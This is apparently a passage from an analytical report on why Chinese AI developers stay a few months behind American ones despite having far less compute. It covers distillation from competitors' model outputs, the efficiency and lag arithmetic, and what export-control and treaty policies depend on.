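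Chinese developers also save compute by copying methods that others have already tested. In late 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Several competitors had their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained the original R1 with about a tenth of o1's compute, though the figure for o1 is a guess. Once OpenAI had shown that the approach worked, others could reproduce it with fewer failed attempts. SemiAnalysis describes the same process with earlier models, such as DeepSeek's V3, which nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-4o in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o's release.

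Epoch AI doubts that copying alone can make up for a tenfold difference in computing power. A developer who learned a competitor's method on the day of release might still need three months to train a model with it. American companies can copy Chinese methods too, and can do so more easily because Chinese developers publish so many of their models.

### Training on other models' outputs

A developer can copy some of a model's abilities without knowing how its maker trained it. The developer sends the model many questions, saves the answers and any reasoning the model shows, and trains its own model to produce similar text. AI companies usually call this distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing it with Claude.

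In one published example, DeepSeek trained smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family on the outputs of its R1 model. The table gives the share of questions each model answered correctly on AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Weights used for each word fragment | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
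| Qwen trained on R1's outputs | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Qwen trained on R1's outputs | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Qwen trained on R1's outputs | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student model performed almost as well as its teacher, but the smallest lost most of the ability. Distillation does not need much data. About 4 billion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, are enough to distil R1. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude.

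Epoch AI's rough guess is that distillation cuts the compute needed by a factor of several across a broad range of abilities, and by much more for a narrow one such as mathematics. The evidence is thin, because each study measures savings differently. Distilled models tend to do worse on tasks outside the tests their makers had in mind, which may be one reason K3.1 Pro did less well with real users. Distillation also works only on models that outsiders can use. If American companies keep their strongest models private or limit them to chosen customers, Chinese developers will have to learn from weaker ones.

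### Algorithmic efficiency

Chinese developers have also made their own advances. DeepSeek invented a way to reduce the memory a model needs while it answers, and a method of reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and error, that uses less computing power. A shortage of chips gives engineers a good reason to look for such savings. It also makes risky ideas easier to try, because a failed run wastes less computing power.

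Developers with more chips can also use methods that save computing power. OpenAI and Google made most of the larger advances in these methods, including the basic design of today's language models, and some of the advances save more computing power in larger models. American companies also pay better. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

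The American company with the most compute does not always have the best model. Anthropic was using about two-thirds as much compute as OpenAI at the end of 2025, and its Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch AI's index in November 2026, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Skill can evidently make up for a modest shortage of chips, but it is much less clear that it could make up for a tenfold shortage without others' work to copy.

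### What the extra compute is for

The final training run is a poor measure of how a developer benefits from compute. OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and serving users in 2025, and gave research a larger share in 2024. Most of the research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to training the models OpenAI released. Half of its fleet at the end of 2025 was about 870,000 H100-equivalents. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy 29,000 of them, a little over 3 per cent, for 100 days.

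Experiments need so much compute because a change that helps a small model may not help a large one. With ten times the compute, a developer can try ten times as many ideas, or test the same number at a much larger scale. MiniMax and Zhipu also spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so copying has not eliminated this expense.

Reinforcement learning is becoming another large use of computing power. The model attempts a task many times, software or another model grades the attempts, and training makes the successful steps more likely. Each attempt at a long programming task may produce many thousands of tokens, and most failed attempts improve the model little. Z.ai kept the same underlying model for GLM-5.3 and got every improvement from this later stage of training, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on K3, with substantially more compute for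 reinforcement learning. Chinese developers have therefore lately been improving their models with a method that uses many chips.

Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), by the researcher Nathan Lambert, suggests that closed developers could pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users. To do that, a company needs many users and enough chips to serve them.

Serving people can soon take more compute than training did. K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion of its weights for each token, at roughly two operations per weight. If 100 million people each used 10,000 tokens a day, the total would be

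10⁸ × 10⁴ × 2 × 1.04 × 10¹¹ ≈ 2.1 × 10²³ operations a day.

Over four weeks, that much computing equals the training run for Kimi K2.5. Generating text would take more chips than this implies, because chips often sit idle while they wait for data from memory.

Chinese developers describe much the same problem. DeepSeek's founder complained about the chip embargo in 2024, and the company later attributed V3.2's narrower knowledge of the world to having less compute for training, in its report on the model. At a Beijing conference in January 2026, Justin Lin, who then led work on Alibaba's Qwen models, said meeting customers' demand took most of his team's resources, while OpenAI could put huge amounts of compute into the next generation. He gave Chinese companies less than a 20 per cent chance of overtaking the American leaders within three to five years. Tang Jie of Zhipu has said the gap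 may be widening. Executives who want more chips have a reason to emphasise the shortage, but Lin's account fits what is known about how developers divide their compute.

### How long a tenth of the compute should delay a developer

Suppose better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given capability every eight months. A developer with one-tenth of the leader's compute then has to wait for the requirement to fall tenfold, which takes

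8 months × log₂ 10 ≈ 27 months.

The wait is shorter if the developer can save compute in other ways. The last column below assumes that distillation cuts the compute needed to a quarter, which leaves a 2.5-fold disadvantage.

| Time for algorithms to halve the compute needed | Wait with one-tenth of the compute | Wait if distillation also saves three-quarters |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 13 months | 5 months |
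| 6 months | 20 months | 8 months |
| 8 months | 27 months | 11 months |
| 12 months | 40 months | 16 months |

Nearly all these waits are longer than the observed gap. DeepSeek's updated R1 matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score after three months with an eighth of the compute, while the formula gives a wait of 24 months at the eight-month rate. At that rate, a lag of three to seven months would correspond to the leader having only 1.3 to 1.8 times as much compute as the follower.

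The formula's biggest weakness is the assumption that both developers put the same share of their chips into training. If the leader uses 3 per cent of its chips for a training run, a developer with a tenth as many can match the run immediately by using 30 per cent. That leaves it with fewer chips for experiments and customers, the squeeze Lin described.

The formula also holds the follower's compute fixed. If the follower upgraded its chips at the rate Nvidia's improve, which Del Sozzo and colleagues measure as a doubling in speed every 1.43 years, its wait would fall from 27 months to 18. If its compute doubled every nine months, the wait would be 14 months. The eight-month rate is also an assumption, and progress comes in jumps. A developer that learns of a method like the one behind o1 can save several years' worth of compute at once.

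If the ratio between two developers' compute stays the same, so does the lag between them, whatever the exact rate. Epoch AI thinks total compute has grown at broadly similar rates in China and the United States, which could explain why the gap in ability has been fairly steady. A steady lag is therefore weak evidence that compute doesn't matter. A large change in the ratio would be a better test, and Epoch AI expects one soon if American companies finish the data centres they are building while export controls hold back Chinese companies.

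### What each policy needs to be true

Supporters of export controls cannot easily cite test scores as evidence, since China is only a few months behind after four years of controls. Their case is stronger for uses that require many copies of a model. One copy of a capable model might be enough to help design a weapon, but a large hacking campaign or an economy full of AI workers needs millions, and a country with ten times the compute can run about ten times as many.

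The argument for selling American chips to China depends on compute being important, but not too important. Sales would give Washington no leverage if Chinese developers could manage without the chips, but if they badly need them for experiments and reinforcement learning, each sale helps them catch up with American developers.

Beijing's policy depends on Chinese developers staying close to the leaders despite having weaker chips, until China's chip factories catch up. Copying has made this possible so far, but it requires American companies to keep publishing or selling something worth copying.

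States that buy or host compute currently benefit from published AI models. India or the UAE can download a model that is a few months old and run it on its chips without paying for the research. They would lose this advantage if Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models, and Alibaba has recently moved in that direction. The case for subsidising chip factories depends on fewer assumptions, because a sudden loss of chips would hurt the governments that do so whether or not compute gives anyone a lead.

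A treaty that limits training runs works only while dangerous abilities need a lot of compute. If the compute needed keeps halving every eight months, an ability that takes 29,000 H100s to train today would take about 1,800 in 32 months, too few for inspectors to find easily. Distillation could also let a developer stay under the limit by training on the outputs of another developer's government-approved model.

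The claim that compute will soon become decisive depends on AI doing AI research. A company with more chips can run more copies of its best model as researchers. Their discoveries improve the next model, which then does better research. The company can keep each new model to itself during this process. In April 2026, Epoch AI considered the benefit "maybe noticeable but not game-changing" but expected that to change within a few years. Dario Amodei's argument that a temporary lead could become permanent depends on the same process.

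For research by AI systems to make compute decisive, adding more AI researchers would have to keep producing useful results, even though they and their experiments compete for the same chips. The results would also have to stay secret. If Chinese developers could still copy each advance within a few months, faster American research would speed them up too, although a lag of the same length would then mean a larger gap in capability. A four-month lag now equals about 8 points on Epoch AI's index, and would equal about 16 if AI doubled the pace of progress. If the lag grew while the ratio of American to Chinese compute did not, that would be an early sign that AI research was making compute decisive.
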